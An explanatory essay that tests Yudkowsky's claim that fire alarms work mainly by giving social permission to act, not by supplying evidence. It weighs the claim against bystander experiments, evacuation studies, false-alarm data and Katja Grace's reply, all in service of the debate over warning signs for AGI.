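# Do Alarms Give Permission or Evidence? Objections to the Permission View

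## The claim that alarms grant permission, and the experiment behind it

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence, a "fire alarm" is an event that would make everyone accept that a dangerous kind of AI is close and that it is time to act. The AI in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about advanced AI, popularized the phrase in a 2017 essay. He argued that no such alarm will ever sound.

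Yudkowsky's argument begins with the claim that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to react, and that it adds little to anyone's estimate of the danger. This is the permission view. The rival evidence view, which is closer to what most people would say, is that an alarm gets people to act mainly by changing how likely they think the danger is.

### From smoke to AGI

Yudkowsky argued that smoke coming from under a door is good evidence of fire, while a ringing alarm is weaker evidence because so many alarms are false. He could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was a real fire. Yet people hesitate over the smoke and walk out for the alarm. If doubt about the fire were holding them back, they would hesitate more at the alarm. He therefore thought they were held back by fear of looking foolish in front of people who may not share their worry.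 The alarm removes that fear because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky also thought that people who hesitate at smoke misread their own feeling. They sincerely believe that they are unsure about the fire and do not want to waste their time. For AGI, he proposed a way to check. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and finds this too uncertain to act on. The test asks them to imagine the same 50%, but with everyone on Earth agreeing on the figure and on what to do about it. If that feels very different, the probability was not what made them nervous. The test is clever because it holds the estimate fixed and changes only whether other people agree. But it relies on introspection, and the scenario is hard to imagine cleanly because learning that everyone agrees with an estimate is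 ordinarily a reason to trust it more.

Yudkowsky did not deny that there would be warning signs of AGI, but he predicted that people would always be able to argue about them. He based this partly on history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they built a machine that flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people doing the work can be so wrong only two or three years beforehand, outsiders have little hope of reading the signs.

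Another part concerned what an achievement in AI proves. When a machine does something that people thought required general intelligence, either AI is more advanced than expected or the task was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky thought that the computer Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly showed researchers that narrow methods were enough for chess. He considered AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, more significant because its methods seemed more general. But he granted that anyone could publicly argue the opposite, and that he couldn't know whether a victory at Go comes ten years before AGI or fifty.

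Yudkowsky also looked at what leading researchers had said would convince them that AGI was near: seeing how to build it with their current tools, no longer finding their own work difficult, or being truly impressed by a machine's intelligence. He expected none of this to happen until AGI had more or less arrived. He also suspected that much expert talk about timing was social performance, citing a conference panel and a survey of AI researchers.

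He concluded categorically that, short of a running AGI, no sign will be recognised by everybody and let people act without worrying that they are too early. Anyone who waits for the alarm before starting work will therefore start too late, and should start now, while it still feels awkward.

Signs of AGI might well stay arguable even if Yudkowsky was wrong about how alarms work. But an arguable sign can still shift people's estimates, and on the evidence view a large enough shift will lead them to act. So the argument that most people will do nothing because the signs are arguable depends on the permission view being true.

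### The smoke-room experiment

Yudkowsky cited a famous social psychology experiment as evidence. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had students fill out a questionnaire in a room and then let smoke into it. Among students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it. When three real participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups (38%). The other five groups stayed in the room even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

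The 38% understates how much the students inhibited one another, because it counts groups, and any one of three people could have reported the smoke for the group. If the three had acted independently, each with the 75% chance of a lone student, all three would have kept silent only 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 of the time, which is under 2%. About 98% of the groups should therefore have reported the smoke. Three independent people would produce a group rate of 38% if each had a 14% or 15% chance of reporting, which is close to the 10% for students among actors. Strangers with no instructions seem to have inhibited one another almost as much as actors told to look unconcerned inhibited the students with them.

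Eight groups is a small sample, but luck is a poor explanation for a gap this large. Even if a lone student had only a 50% chance of reporting, and the three students in each group acted independently, five or more of the eight groups would stay silent only about once in 800 tries.

Later research supports the general pattern. *Bystander Effect*, a textbook chapter by Barleben and O'Mahony, cites as its main support a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida that pooled 56 comparisons between people alone and people in groups. In 48 of them, the lone person helped more often. About 75% of people helped when alone, and fewer than 53% when in company. Yudkowsky seems to have been broadly right in guessing that the effect would survive psychology's replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings fail when other researchers repeat the studies.

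Most of this research, however, is about helping a stranger in trouble, whereas the smoke threatened the participants themselves. The presence of other people also does not always suppress action. Barleben and O'Mahony also describe work by Mark Levine and Simon Crowther, who showed people footage of a man attacking a woman. Women said they would be more likely to step in if they were surrounded by other women, and less likely if they were surrounded by men.

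These results don't explain why the students sat still. Latané and Darley concluded that passive company had changed how people interpreted the smoke. A student who sees two others go on writing comes to think that the smoke is probably harmless. They based this partly on what participants said afterwards. Yudkowsky interpreted the same percentages differently. In his account, the student still suspects a fire but does not want to be the one who makes a fuss.

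A third candidate is diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone hopes that somebody else will go first and bear the trouble. *Bystander Apathy*, an earlier post on the internet forum LessWrong, describes it as one of the main drivers in the standard model. Another experiment that Latané and Darley published in 1968 shows its effect more clearly. Students in separate rooms heard a fellow participant, really a recording, apparently have a seizure over an intercom. They could not tell how the other listeners were reacting, so calm faces could not mislead them, but they were still slower to get help when they believed that more people were listening. In the smoke room, people could see each other, so calm faces could mislead them. But one person can report smoke for everybody, so some of those who stayed silent may simply have been waiting for someone else to get up.

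### How other people's calm works on a person

The dispute between Yudkowsky's reading and Latané and Darley's reflects a distinction that Deutsch and Gerard drew in 1955, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. People may follow others because what others do is evidence about the facts, which is informational influence, or to avoid their disapproval, which is normative influence. Deutsch and Gerard say that the two commonly occur together, and their results show how hard it is to separate them.

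Deutsch and Gerard borrowed a task from the psychologist Solomon Asch. Students at New York University had to say which of three lines matched a given line, which is easy, while three other people gave the same wrong answer on 24 of the 36 trials. When students sat face to face with the three, who were working for the experimenters, they went along with the wrong answer an average of 7.08 times. When students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button, the average fell to 5.92. When the experimenters kept the partitions but offered theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, the average rose to 12.47, and seven of the fifteen students in that condition spoke of feeling an obligation to the others.

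So hiding people from one another removed about a sixth of the conformity. The rest can't all be called informational, because many of the students had not understood that nobody could identify their answers, and they probably still had some fear of what the others would think. The ticket condition shows that normative pressure can be strong even among strangers who cannot see each other, once they feel that they belong to a group.

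Yudkowsky calls what happened in the smoke room pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately doubt or worry, but each takes the others' outward calm as a sign that they do not. The idea goes back to the psychologist Floyd Allport in the 1920s. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) reviews the research since then and gives Latané and Darley's account of how it arises among bystanders. On their account, nobody in a crowd wants to be the first to raise what might be a false alarm. Showing alarm may be embarrassing, and it may commit a person to doing something before they have thought it through. Each person therefore acts calm while deciding what to do, and the others see only the calm behavior.

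It is odd that this fools anyone, since each person knows that their own calm is an act. Miller gives two explanations. One is that people overestimate how much of their inner state shows, so a frightened bystander believes they look more frightened than everyone else. The other is that people see they are all behaving alike, but think fear of embarrassment affects them more than it affects others. In a 1987 study by Miller and Cathy McFarland, participants who were confused by an assignment and admitted that embarrassment had kept them from asking about it thought the others had stayed silent because they understood it.

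*The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance*, a paper in the theory of knowledge, starts from a definition of pluralistic ignorance that Jens Christian Bjerring and colleagues proposed in 2014. Everyone in a group believes some proposition but thinks that all the others reject it. Everyone also acts as if they rejected it themselves, and treats the others' behaviour as strong evidence of what the others believe. The paper adds the condition that people hide their belief because they expect some social cost from showing it. Social cost here means the embarrassment or loss of standing that a person expects from acting on a danger that others may not see.

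With that addition, the definition includes both kinds of influence, which makes pluralistic ignorance awkward to cite as proof of the permission view. Suppose the proposition is "this smoke may be dangerous". Social cost explains why each student looks calm, and the calm faces then persuade each student that the others see no danger. A student can then sit still for a normative reason, "they will think me a fool", or an informational one, "they are probably right". Yudkowsky's argument requires the normative reason to be the main one, but Latané and Darley's conclusion favours the informational one.

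The last idea the argument needs is common knowledge, which Yudkowsky said an alarm creates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains it with a class whose instructor is going to be late. If each student has heard this privately, they all know it, but each may think that nobody else does. If one student then says it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that too, and so on without end. The students have learned nothing new about the instructor, but each can now rely on what the others know.

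Like the student who speaks up, an alarm creates common knowledge, but only that it is ringing and that people leave when it rings. It cannot strictly be common knowledge that there is a fire, because most alarms are false, whereas the instructor really is late. The permission view doesn't require common knowledge of a fire, because a person who walks out needs to know only that the others will think it normal, and they will think so whether or not there is a fire.

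### A rule for leaving

A simple rule makes it easier to see what would count for or against each view. Let *p* be the probability that a person gives to a fire, and *L* the loss that they avoid by leaving if there is one. Let *c* be the practical cost of leaving, such as interrupted work and a walk down the stairs, and *s* the social cost. The person leaves when

*pL* > *c* + *s*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *L* is 100, *c* is 5, and smoke alone makes a person think a fire is 20% likely.

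| Situation | *p* | *s* | *pL* | *c* + *s* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, alone | 0.20 | 0 | 20 | 5 | Leaves |
| Smoke, afraid of embarrassment | 0.20 | 20 | 20 | 25 | Stays |
| Smoke, reassured by calm company | 0.04 | 0 | 4 | 5 | Stays |
| Afraid of embarrassment, then an alarm removes the social cost | 0.20 | 0 | 20 | 5 | Leaves |
| Afraid of embarrassment, then an alarm raises the probability | 0.30 | 20 | 30 | 25 | Leaves |

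A person who fears embarrassment stays at a probability of 0.20, because 20 is less than 25. An alarm that removes the embarrassment gets them to leave the room. So does an alarm that leaves the embarrassment unchanged but raises the probability to 0.30. An observer at the door sees the person leave in both cases and can't tell which alarm it was. The smoke room experiment has the same problem, since embarrassment and reassurance both keep people seated who would have left if alone.

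The alarm does not have to be very informative, either. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the danger is real than if it is not. Raising the probability of danger from 0.20 to 0.30 takes a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7. The person in this example was already close to leaving, and someone further from that point would need stronger evidence. Still, an alarm that is usually false can easily have a likelihood ratio of 1.7. Frequent false alarms are therefore a weak argument against the evidence view when the person hearing the alarm has already noticed smoke.

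Yudkowsky, however, compared smoke without an alarm to an alarm without smoke, and here the rule gives his argument more support. Suppose that a person stays when there is smoke and leaves when there is an alarm, although the alarm gives them a lower probability of fire. If *L* and *c* are the same both times, it follows logically that *s* was higher with the smoke, because nothing else in the rule can account for the difference.

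The comparison's weak point is the probability of fire, which should be the person's own estimate after looking around the room. Smoke may be better evidence than an alarm when each is taken by itself, but a person who sees smoke while others carry on writing may still be less worried than one who hears an alarm. If so, the comparison gives no reason to think that an alarm makes leaving less embarrassing. An alarm that stops everyone's work may also make leaving easier for practical reasons unrelated to embarrassment.

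So watching people walk out of buildings can't show which view is right. To decide between them, we need cases where the probability of a fire changes while the social penalty for leaving stays the same, or the reverse, or cases where somebody has asked people what they believed.

Critics have raised two kinds of objection to the permission view, and the AI researcher Katja Grace discussed both in a long 2021 reply. The first is that alarms provide real information, and that people who hesitate in company may be reasonably unsure rather than conforming. The second is that people and societies often act on dangers without any moment of common knowledge, so the lack of an alarm for AGI need not stop anyone from acting.

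## What fire alarms do to the people who hear them

Researchers have filmed and questioned people who hear fire alarms, and many of them stay where they are. Yudkowsky's comparison of smoke with alarms, however, depends on people hesitating over smoke but walking out when a bell rings. He treated this as something every reader already knew, and it does fit school drills.

### How readily people leave

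Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, denies that alarms reliably get groups to act. Her most striking example is a filmed British rerun of the smoke-room experiment, with a smoke alarm added. The person alone jumps up to investigate, while the people sitting among actors stay in the room as the alarm rings. Dominic Abrams, the professor in the film, told Grace that the participants were real. He also recalled that people in groups were always slower to respond, even when none of them was an actor. But he and his colleagues never wrote the experiment up, so it is only anecdotal evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

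Grace also describes a film in which people hear an alarm and wait, some of them increasingly nervous, for somebody to tell them what to do. They leave at once when a person in a vest tells them to go. She quotes tweets about people ignoring alarms in an airport, a hospital and a subway station. The tweets show that this happens but not how often, since few people tweet about an alarm they obeyed. The 1979 fire at the Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. Grace quotes Ed Galea, an evacuation researcher, who says that diners who could smell the smoke and hear the alarms thought they had time to finish meals they had paid for. She is unsure how well supported the social explanation is.

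Drills give better evidence. Guylène Proulx, who studied evacuations for the National Research Council of Canada, filmed drills in four mid-rise apartment buildings with about 100 apartments each (*Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm*, 1994). Residents had received a memo announcing a drill in the coming week, and the printed safety procedures required everyone to leave or move to a place of refuge. The quickest residents set off after 30 seconds and the slowest after more than 24 minutes. Most of those who heard the alarm set off after about two and a half minutes.

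Fear of looking foolish can't explain much of that delay. A family at home has no strangers watching, and the memo had told everyone in the building that they were expected to leave. People at home have to dress, find their keys and collect their children before they leave. But the drills are a problem for the evidence view too. Residents who had read the memo had good reason to think the bell was only the drill, and they left anyway. So an alarm can get people out of a building while giving them almost no evidence of a fire.

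People in offices respond to alarms faster. Fire Engineering's *Minimizing Evacuation Response Times in Fires* reports unannounced drills in three Canadian government offices, where more than 1,000 trained occupants took an average of 50 seconds to start leaving. This is the best support for Yudkowsky's observation, because the occupants started leaving promptly even though they were with other people. But they had also been taught exactly what to do, unlike passengers in a railway station.

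For *To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency*, Proulx and Sime (1991) ran five evacuations of an underground station in Newcastle, changing what passengers heard each time. When only a bell rang, people on the concourse took more than eight minutes to start moving. When staff watching on cameras made repeated announcements about what was wrong and where to go, people started within about a minute and a half, and the station was empty in under six minutes. They ran each kind of exercise only once, but the difference in response times is large.

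Everyone in the station could hear the bell and knew that the others could too. If passengers had lacked only a public signal that made it safe to leave, the bell should have been enough. The bell gave no cause, location or instructions, while the announcements gave all three, so the comparison can't show which one mattered. An official voice telling everyone to leave also gives clearer permission than a bell.

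### A siren and a calm companion

The closest published equivalent of Abrams's film is the experiment Kinateder and Warren report in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (2016). They gave 150 people at Brown University a dull picture-matching task and, ten minutes in, set off a siren and a flashing light on the wall. Some participants were alone, and others stood next to an actor who either glanced at the alarm and kept working, or walked out. Half the participants did this in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy, with a computer-generated figure in place of the actor.

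| What the companion did | Left the real room | Left the virtual room |
|---|---|---|
| No companion | 17 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Walked out | 23 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Carried on working | 3 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

In the real room, 12% of people who heard the siren with a calm companion left. In the smoke-room experiment, 10% of students sitting with passive actors reported the smoke. The comparison is rough, because Latané and Darley used two actors and counted reports of smoke rather than departures. Still, a siren that both people could plainly hear seems to have been little better than smoke at getting people to act when those around them stayed passive.

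A defender of the permission view can answer that the actor took the permission away, because someone who shrugs off an alarm makes it embarrassing to obey. That may well be true, but Yudkowsky had said that an alarm guarantees people won't be embarrassed if they leave. If the actor can make leaving embarrassing, the alarm doesn't guarantee this, and the permission comes from the people in the room.

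Kinateder and Warren also asked participants afterwards to rate the risk they had felt, from 0 to 100. If calm company works by lowering people's estimate of the danger, participants with a calm companion should have given lower ratings, and those who gave higher ratings should have been more likely to leave. Neither pattern showed up reliably. Chance alone would produce differences this large between the three conditions about 8% of the time, and the ratings did not help predict who left. This counts against the evidence view, and few studies of alarms have tested it this way. But each participant gave only one rating, after the event, and half of them were in a virtual room where no real fire could reach them.

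The results from the virtual room hint at the same thing. The figure that walked out raised the number leaving by six, just as the real actor did. The figure that stayed lowered it by only three, compared with fourteen in the real room. Participants believed the figure was a recording of an earlier participant, and a recording can't judge them for leaving. If calm companions hold people back mainly through embarrassment, a recording should hold them back less, and it did. But the effect may also have been smaller because far fewer people left the virtual room when alone, so there were fewer for the figure to hold back. In addition, 68% of those in the virtual room thought the alarm was part of the experiment.

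### Why people go when they do go

Grace works through a long list of ways in which an alarm might get people out of a building, and several of them fit neither view. To hold everything on her list, the earlier rule for leaving, *pL* > *c* + *s*, needs another term, *r*, for reasons to leave that have nothing to do with fire. The person then leaves when

*pL* + *r* > *c* + *s*.

An alarm works as evidence if it raises *p*, as permission if it lowers *s*, and as neither if it raises *r*.

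| Mechanism | Main effect | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Waking or alerting people who have noticed nothing | Raises *p* | Evidence |
| Impersonal evidence that a person can cite | Lowers *s* | Permission that depends on evidence |
| A face-saving excuse | Lowers *s* | Permission |
| Authority | Raises *r* | Neither |
| Norms | Raises *r* | Neither |
| An earlier commitment | Raises *r* | Neither |
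| Unbearable noise | Raises *r* | Neither |

Grace guesses that alarms help mostly by alerting people who have little or no sign of a fire, such as those who are asleep. Her evidence is thin. When she searched for stories of alarms saving lives, she found some about people whom an alarm had woken at night or warned from another part of the building, but none about people whom an alarm had freed from sitting in smoke with their friends. She admits that the second kind would make a poor story. It bothers her that she recalls fire statistics in which most of the people who died had been awake. Those statistics are only weak evidence against her guess, because sleepers whom alarms wake in time don't appear among the dead.

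The mechanism closest to Yudkowsky's is evidence that a person can point to. When Grace smells smoke and gets up to look for a fire, she suspects her friends think she is foolish. When an alarm rings, the same search looks reasonable because it no longer depends on her sense of smell or her judgment. She risks less embarrassment, even if she hardly changes her own estimate of the chance of a fire. Unlike Yudkowsky's version, this mechanism comes in degrees and works without everyone hearing the same signal at the same time. It also requires other people to trust the alarm somewhat, since Grace couldn't justify her search by pointing to a device that everyone knew rang at random.

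People don't have to believe a face-saving excuse for it to work. Grace's example is a frail mother who insists on going outside at the first whiff of smoke. Her son can take her out as an act of care without revealing whether he was frightened. Grace predicts that free beer in the car park would work too. She offers no tests of this, but a face-saving excuse is the purest case of permission on her list because it doesn't change the probability of a fire.

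Grace thinks authority is a big part of why people leave. She has mostly seen buildings empty at schools and student dormitories, where anyone who stays can expect trouble with the university police or the fire brigade. Norms have a similar but milder effect when leaving is what a cooperative person does. An earlier commitment can also bind someone who has said, "I'm not worried about this smoke, but I'll go if the alarm rings." Grace doubts that this explains much about how people respond to fires, although she suspects that people treat AI this way. The noise can also drive people out. She once fled an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that she had stopped worrying about fire, but the sound was still horrible.

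Permission removes a penalty for leaving, while authority and norms impose a penalty for staying. They are easy to confuse because all three are social. Authority and norms would move even a person who was sure that there was no fire and had never been embarrassed. They also reduce embarrassment as a side effect, because once everybody has an ordinary reason to go outside, going outside no longer looks like fear, so *s* falls as *r* rises. A defender of the permission view could fairly claim this side effect, but the alarm's power would then come from whoever wrote the rule.

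Grace argues that the authorities themselves escape embarrassment because they aren't reacting to the alarm on their own judgment. Whoever writes an evacuation policy does so months earlier and somewhere else, so a cautious policy doesn't make them look scared, and the staff who enforce it are only following instructions. She concludes that alarms are social machinery built by people. She doubts that anyone would hurry outside if a natural object with the same sensitivity to fire went off. Yudkowsky was looking for an event in the world that would serve as an alarm for AI, but Grace's account suggests that institutions would have to make one.

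### A fire without a bell

The October 2003 fire at the Cook County Administration Building in Chicago gives some idea of what moves people when there is no general alarm. Six people died in a stairwell whose doors locked behind anyone who entered. *Occupant Behavior and Evacuation during the Chicago Cook County Administration Building Fire* (Proulx and Reid, 2006) reports the results of questionnaires sent to people who worked in the 36-storey building. Of those who replied, 89 had been inside during the fire. Nobody had set off the building's fire alarm. Security staff instead used the loudspeakers to tell people to evacuate the 12th floor, where the fire was, and about two minutes later told everyone to leave.

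Only 30% of respondents thought at first that there was a fire or an emergency. Another 29% assumed there was a minor problem, 29% had no idea, and 12% thought it was a false alarm or a drill. On average, they started to leave five minutes after noticing that something was wrong. One person on the seventh floor continued a conversation after a co-worker mentioned a smell of smoke, then left half an hour later because of the smoke.

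Proulx and Reid asked people why they had left, and allowed more than one answer.

| Reason for leaving | Share of 78 respondents |
|---|---|
| Smelled or saw smoke or flames | 47% |
| Heard an announcement | 31% |
| Other people's behaviour, or talking to them | 27% |
| Was going home anyway | 24% |
| Concern for own safety | 10% |

Smoke comes first, as the evidence view would lead us to expect. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people need a signal to free them to act on smoke, since 73% of respondents were with others when they first noticed something. But people are poor at reporting how others influence them. Most of the students in the smoke room claimed to have paid little attention to the others there, and few office workers would write on a form that they had waited to leave until it was no longer embarrassing. The fire also broke out at about five o'clock on a Friday,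 when people could go home without an excuse.

The first announcement seems to have told people on every floor that something was wrong on the 12th, but it instructed only one floor to leave. Of the 36 people who heard this message first, eight started to evacuate, and those eight had also noticed signs of fire. The rest talked it over with co-workers or got ready to go. People whose first message was addressed to the entire building put away their papers, picked up their belongings and left.

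Both messages are evidence of a fire, and the main difference is who the instructions are for. This is only weak evidence that authority matters, because an order to clear the whole building also suggests a bigger fire and more danger on one's own floor. Two people kept working after a second message because it again named only the 12th floor. One of them left when a third message named the whole building, and the other left when co-workers insisted. Both had decided that the message was not for them, and neither seems to have been waiting for leaving to become respectable.

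### How strong a mostly false alarm is

The strength of an alarm as evidence depends on how much it raises the probability of a fire. An alarm can raise that probability a lot and still leave a fire unlikely, so the fact that most alarms are false doesn't show that they are weak evidence.

Suppose that 1 alarm in 20 is real, so that the chance of a fire after an alarm is 5%. Suppose also that the chance just before it rang was 1 in 100,000, since at any given moment almost no building is on fire. The likelihood ratio is the odds afterwards divided by the odds beforehand:

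(1/19) ÷ (1/99,999) ≈ 5,263.

So the alarm is about 5,300 times more probable if there is a fire than if there is not. Smoke that raised the probability of a fire from the same 1 in 100,000 to an even chance would have a likelihood ratio of about 100,000, nineteen times larger. Even if Yudkowsky is right that smoke is stronger evidence, the alarm is still very strong evidence.

How often a fire alarm is right varies with the system. Of 584,500 alarms reported in Britain in 2011–12, 53.4% turned out not to be fires, according to Designing Buildings' *The causes of false fire alarms in buildings*. That count excludes alarms that someone silences without reporting them, so a kitchen smoke detector is surely wrong more often. Grace half remembers that alarms which call the fire department automatically are right at least 15% of the time.

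A 5% chance of fire may not be enough to make a person leave. With the invented numbers from the earlier table, a loss of 100 from staying in a fire and 5 from leaving, the expected losses are equal. The listener might reasonably stay or go, and an unpleasant noise or a word from a supervisor would be enough to decide it. This may be why the same kind of bell empties one building and not another.

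The likelihood ratio of 5,300 applies only to a listener who has noticed nothing. A student already watching smoke enter a room learns much less from a smoke alarm, because the smoke would set it off whether or not anything was burning. For that student, the ratio might be barely above 1. An alarm is therefore far more informative to a person asleep upstairs than to the people in Yudkowsky's example. This weakens both Grace's objection and Yudkowsky's argument. Alarms may save lives mostly by waking people, but Yudkowsky's analogy concerns people who can already see the smoke, and for them the alarm would have to work in some other way.

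### Whether response follows reliability

If people treat alarms as evidence, they should respond less to alarms that are more often false. Practitioners have little doubt that people do respond less. Proulx's *Why Building Occupants Ignore Fire Alarms* (2000) lists loss of confidence after nuisance alarms among the main reasons people ignore alarms, along with not recognising the signal, not knowing what to do and not hearing it. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Evacuation* attributes the problem mostly to false alarms. It also reports that 94% of building occupants do not know the standard evacuation signal, and people who don't recognise a signal can't take it as either evidence or permission. An expert in The Star's *The alarms that cried wolf* (2026) says that residents become a little less responsive with each false alarm.

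A column in NFPA Journal (2017), a fire-safety magazine, describes an American airport where the alarm went off so often that the porters ignored it unless somebody radioed to say it was real. They wheeled passengers who could not walk well straight through the area where the fire was supposed to be. The porters' rule makes sense on the evidence view, because they had stopped trusting an unreliable source and were waiting for a better one.

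*Residence Hall Inhabitants' Responses to Fire Alarms*, a 2016 survey of college students, provides measurements, which the evidence so far lacks. A quarter of the students admitted to having stayed in their rooms during an earlier alarm, even though a residence hall is where Grace would expect authority to be strongest. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who had stayed rated their likelihood of trying to leave at once at 3.50, compared with 4.03 for the other students, and their likelihood of trying to ignore the alarm at 2.24, compared with 1.50. False alarms may have taught them to stay, or some students may be less inclined to leave during any alarm, which would also explain why they ignored the earlier one.

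Experiments can rule that out by assigning people to more or less reliable alarms. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton did so in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995). Their participants worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, and the alarms were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten responded at roughly the rate at which their alarms were genuine. The rest answered nearly all alarms or nearly none.

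Matching shows that people adjust closely to an alarm's reliability, though it is not the best strategy, since an alarm worth answering once is worth answering every time if nothing else has changed. Embarrassment is a poor explanation for matching, because it happened in a laboratory task where nobody looks timid for answering an alarm. The stakes were low, however, and people might follow the odds less closely when they are frightened.

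In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. With other differences held constant, tornadoes did more harm in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm ratio, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries.

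Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe what people did, so the link to behaviour is an inference, though a natural one. Many people who shelter from a tornado do so at home, where only their family can see them. Fear of looking silly in front of strangers would have little effect there.

People tend to check a warning before they act on it, which also suggests doubt. In the Cook County fire, 32 respondents (39%) tried to find out more before leaving. Someone who already believed in the danger and needed only permission would have no reason to call building security, but only six people did that. Fourteen asked their co-workers, which could be a way to seek either evidence or permission, because the person asking learns both what a colleague knows and whether the colleague would think it odd to leave. In the residence-hall survey, 51% of students said they would probably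 take time to survey the situation, and 71.7% said they would probably join a group. Joining a group is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Lost credibility or lost permission

A defender of the permission view has a good explanation for all these ignored alarms. When an alarm rings falsely every week, people stop believing it, but they also see each other ignore it, so anyone who stands up looks naive. On this account, people stay put because the alarm no longer gives them an excuse to leave. The airport porters fit this explanation as well as they fit the one based on lost credibility.

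However, this reply weakens Yudkowsky's argument, which depended on alarms keeping their social force even though nearly all of them are false. That was his reason for thinking that they don't work as evidence. If false alarms destroy the permission too, something else must sustain it in the buildings where people still walk out. Drills, wardens and rules are the obvious candidates, which leads back to Grace's point about authority.

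Permission can also come from the few people someone is with. The writer in NFPA Journal was once in a restaurant with members of a fire-safety committee when the alarm went off. They were the only group to leave, and from outside they watched other customers walk in as the fire engines arrived. Nothing the other diners did gave them permission to leave. They may have gone because they knew more about fires than the other diners did, or because nobody at their table would laugh at a colleague for getting up.

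The simplest way to separate the two kinds of loss is to test whether false alarms reduce response as much when people are alone as when they are in company. Lost credibility should reduce response in both cases, whereas lost permission should matter only when somebody else is there to see. The laboratory alarms and the tornado warnings both suggest lost credibility, because response to the alarms fell, and tornado casualties rose, where an audience could have had little influence. Neither study compared people alone with people in company, so we can't tell from them how much an audience would add to the effect.

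A better test would change residents' estimate of the danger and their fear of embarrassment separately, in two buildings with equally unreliable alarms. In the first, the manager could tell some residents, each in private, that an engineer has fixed the system and that it will now ring only for real fires. They would then think a fire more likely at the next alarm, but would still expect their neighbours to treat it as a joke. In the second, the manager could announce at a meeting that the alarm is as unreliable as ever, but that nobody should feel silly for going outside when it rings. This would make leaving less embarrassing without changing how likely residents think a fire is. The manager could not order people out, because that would test authority instead. At the next alarm, researchers would record who left and ask everyone how likely they had thought a fire was and what they had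 expected the neighbours to think. If the private message brought more people out, the alarm had mainly lost its credibility, whereas a larger effect from the meeting would mean it had mainly lost its ability to give people permission to leave.

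## Whether staying put in company can be reasonable doubt

In a passage Grace quotes, Latané and Darley write that the students who failed to report the smoke all explained their inaction by saying they had rejected the idea of a fire, not by citing embarrassment. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Several thought it was smog that the experimenters had let in to imitate a city. Two students, from different groups, thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them fill out the questionnaire honestly.

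The students were right that there was no fire. Perhaps they were not conforming, but saw that two other people were not bothered by the odd smoke and sensibly concluded that it was probably nothing.

Grace asks whether groups are too calm or lone people too jumpy, since the experiment shows only that they behave differently. She suggests that a person with one doubtful piece of evidence should often look for more, while a person with three may have enough to let the matter drop. Reporting the smoke was a way to find out more, and the lone students had more need of it. She also considers whether people alone tend to panic and check things unnecessarily, and whether company, including the embarrassment it brings, restrains this tendency. Latané and Darley had considered a similar idea, that company gives people the courage to sit through a danger, but rejected it because the students in groups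 had interpreted the smoke differently and did not claim to have been brave. Grace is less sure, because someone inclined to be fearless might also interpret smoke differently.

The students' being right is weaker support than it seems, because experimenters only use harmless smoke. Anyone who stays put in an experiment will turn out to be right, however badly they reasoned. A person can also be right to leave even though there is no fire. With the invented numbers used earlier, leaving is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fire is above 5%, and someone who leaves at just over 5% will find no fire about nineteen times in twenty.

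### How much a calm neighbour proves

The case for the students is strongest as a calculation. Suppose that a student sees the smoke and thinks there is a 20% chance of a fire. The student also thinks that each neighbour would get up with probability 75% if there were a fire, and 30% if there were not. A neighbour therefore stays seated 25% of the time in a fire and 70% of the time otherwise. If the two neighbours decide independently, the odds of a fire after both have stayed seated are

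(0.20/0.80) × (0.25/0.70)² ≈ 0.032,

which is a probability of about 3%. That is below the 5% at which leaving becomes worthwhile. The same student should leave when alone and stay when in company, and neither choice is biased. Embarrassment plays no part.

The weak point is the assumption that the neighbours have already made up their minds. If everyone is waiting to see what the others do, hardly anybody will have moved yet, whether or not there is a fire. Suppose that by now each neighbour would have got up with probability 10% if there were a fire and 5% if there were not. The odds become

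(0.20/0.80) × (0.90/0.95)² ≈ 0.224,

and the probability falls only to about 18%. The student should still leave.

The second set of numbers looks closer to what happened. In the groups of three, only one student out of 24 reported the smoke in the first four minutes. A student who knew how slowly people in such groups respond would have learned very little from seeing two neighbours stay seated. Some neighbours hadn't seen the smoke at first. Grace points out that lone students typically noticed it in under five seconds, but the first person in a group took 20 seconds, perhaps because people in company avoid looking around so as not to stare.

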